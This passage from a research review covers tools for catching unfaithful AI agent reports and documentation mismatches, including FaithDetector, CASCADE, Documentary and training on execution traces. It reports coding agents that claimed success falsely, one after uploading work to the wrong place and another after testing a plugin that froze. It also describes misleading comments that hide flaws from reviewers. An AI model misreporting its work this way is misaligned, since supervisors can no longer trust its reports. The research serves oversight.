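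A similar approach works on agents' reports. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, a model from late 2026. It picks out the claims in a report and compares each one with the record of the agent's work. Its precision was 90.9% and its recall 87.0%, compared with 78.8% and 59.7% when the researchers just asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. Part of this gain may come from FaithDetector's instructions, which drew on the researchers' own categories of unfaithful claims, while the simpler prompt didn't explain what "unfaithful" meant.

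### Turning documentation into tests

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, check documentation by running code. Applied to `total_price`, their method would work like this:

1. A model writes tests based on the documentation. The docstring promises a sum, so one test expects 10 for [3, 5, 2].
2. The computer runs the tests on the existing function, which returns 5 and fails.
3. The model writes a new function from the same documentation, and the computer runs the tests again. The new function adds up the prices, returns 10 and passes.
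4. CASCADE reports a mismatch if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse.

The new function guards against faulty tests. If the model had miscalculated the expected result as 11, the new function would fail too, and CASCADE would ignore the test.

Kiecker and colleagues tested this on 71 Java functions whose developers had later corrected the documentation, along with the 71 corrected versions. The table shows how each safeguard affected the results. (The published counts add up to 70 mismatches, not 71.)

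| Version of CASCADE | Mismatches found | Mismatches missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the existing code only | 41 | 29 | 27 |
| Also requires that new code passes a failed test | 17 | 53 | 3 |
| Also requires that new code breaks no passed test | 15 | 55 | 2 |

The full version has a precision of 88% but a recall of only 21%, so the absence of a warning is poor evidence that the documentation is right. Precision depends on how common mismatches are. It fell to 39% when only one function in ten had wrong documentation, because many more functions had correct documentation and could cause false alarms.

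Results on real software were similar, although Kiecker and colleagues mostly used an older model there. In the nine projects for which they give counts, CASCADE checked 7,756 functions and raised 74 alarms. Thirty were correct, and 13 were serious enough to report to the projects' developers, who have fixed 10. In several cases the error was in the code rather than the documentation. For example, one function was documented as returning random numbers across a very wide range, but it crashed near the top of that range because of a rounding error.

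In the two false alarms in the table, the documentation was vague, and the new tests and the new code made the same wrong assumption. Neither CASCADE nor DocPrism can solve a related problem with AI-written code. Suppose a user asks for the total price, and an agent writes a function that returns the largest price, with a docstring that accurately describes the function. The docstring and the code agree, so only a comparison with the user's request would reveal the mistake.

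### What ordinary documentation leaves out

Documentation can also be accurate but incomplete. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* offers a way to measure this. The researchers collected 480 expected outputs from the tests of real Python projects, keeping only tests that GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, could answer fully when it saw the code. When given only each function's first line and original docstring, the same model predicted 58.3% of the outputs correctly.

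So for about two outputs in five, a model that could succeed with the code could not succeed with the words alone. Missing docstrings may explain part of this loss. In another set of functions from the same pool of projects, fewer than half had a docstring.

The researchers' tool, Documentary, is designed to write fuller docstrings. A model writes a new function from the current docstring, compares it with the original function, and revises the docstring to cover the differences. This raised the share of correct predictions to 74.2%, compared with 70.2% for docstrings the model wrote in one step. Documentary costs less than one US cent and takes about half a minute per function.

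The model's docstrings still need checking, because when it judged that a docstring fully captured a function, tests confirmed this only 66.4% of the time. One of the paper's examples describes a function that reads a list of websites with permission to use a service. The docstring adds that an empty list allows all websites, which is the opposite of what an empty list of permissions normally means. A supervisor who trusted that sentence could badly misjudge the program's security.

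These results suggest that supervisors who read only descriptions will miss much of what the code does. This is an inference, because the experiment measured a small model's predictions, not people's decisions to accept or reject code changes.

### What running the code can establish

Running a program shows what it does for a given input, and a misleading name or comment can't change the result. But choosing the inputs and knowing the right answers is difficult. For example, if `total_price` returns the largest item instead of the sum, it still passes a test with the list [5], because both are 5.

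Several of the false reports that Yang and colleagues examined came with passing tests. One agent had to make sure all the tables in a database had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported success, but its code skipped tables that had already been partly converted. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should "start normally". When the user tried it with the real program, it froze.

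Tests also miss problems that don't affect outputs. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code's changes passed every test even when it followed the outdated file. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) cites a March 2026 note by the evaluation group METR titled "Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main". Judging by that title, human maintainers look for more than passing tests.

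If the agent also writes the tests, they may repeat its misunderstanding, as tests written by the small models in Abdelsalam and colleagues' study often did. It should therefore help if someone other than the code's author writes the expected results, basing them on the user's request.

Some claims are simple enough for ordinary software to check, such as whether a file changed, whether a test ran, or whether a pull request contains a particular commit. Yang and colleagues cite Hasan and Biswas's recommendation to tie agents' status reports to records of these facts. This would have caught the agent that reported "Done" after uploading its work to the wrong place, but it would not catch a false claim about what a function returns.

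### Comparing reviews with and without the words

Another possible safeguard is to review the same change twice, once with its comments and description and once without them, and to send any disagreement between the reviews to a person. If the reviewer finds a flaw only in the second case, a false assurance in the comments or description may have hidden it.

The evidence for this is indirect. Mitropoulos and colleagues often restored detection by removing a misleading description, but they did not measure how many false alarms a routine comparison would cause. AI reviewers sometimes change their verdict when they see the same code again, so the description would not be the cause of many disagreements. Repeating both reviews would help separate chance from a real effect, but each change would then need four reviews instead of one.

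The review without words also misses some faults. A reviewer who couldn't see the name and docstring of `total_price` would have no reason to object to it. Disagreement is also useful when only the ordinary review finds a fault, but such cases mean the review without words can't simply replace the ordinary one.

It may work better to ask the reviewer of the bare code to describe what the code does, and then compare that description with the agent's. Differences between the descriptions would show where to look, which comparing two verdicts wouldn't. DocPrism's first step similarly has a model summarise the code, but that model sees the documentation first.

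### Training models on execution traces

Developers can also try to make models better at following code. An execution trace records which lines a program runs and how its variables change. A trace of `total_price` running on [3, 5, 2] would show `result` changing from 3 to 5. Software can produce many traces automatically, so developers can train models on what code does without relying on anyone's description of it.

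*CWM* (2025) presents an open model trained to predict traces. The model got 88% of CRUXEval's outputs right when it wrote out the full trace, and 94.0% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Writing out the trace used fewer tokens, averaging 497 compared with 1,164 for ordinary language.

Other researchers translate the traces into ordinary language before training. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that training on raw traces may generalise poorly and make a model forget other skills. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) used another model to put traces from about 30 million functions into words. It then trained its models further by rewarding correct output predictions. Its training data excludes the longest runs, those with traces of more than 10,000 events.

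A model rewarded only for its final output can learn to reach the right answer through faulty steps. To address this, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, insert print statements into programs and reward the model for correctly predicting the intermediate values these print. Their model scored 82.9% on REval, which asks about intermediate steps as well as outputs, compared with 77.3% for GPT-4o and 72.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier *CodeReasoner* (2025).

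These scores show that training can make fairly small models better at following code. Neither CRUXEval nor REval contains deliberately false names or comments, so it is only an inference that such models would also be harder to mislead. Translating traces into words could even work against this. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* lists the translation's ability to explain what an operation is for as an advantage, but a translator that reads a false name may write a false explanation into the training data.

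Training on execution traces of misnamed programs might help more. A function's variables take the same values in the same order whether it is called `total_price` or `largest_price`, so a model that learned to predict those values under both names might rely less on the name. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, models improved very little on misnamed code when half of their training examples had accurate names, which suggests that the training data should include many false names.
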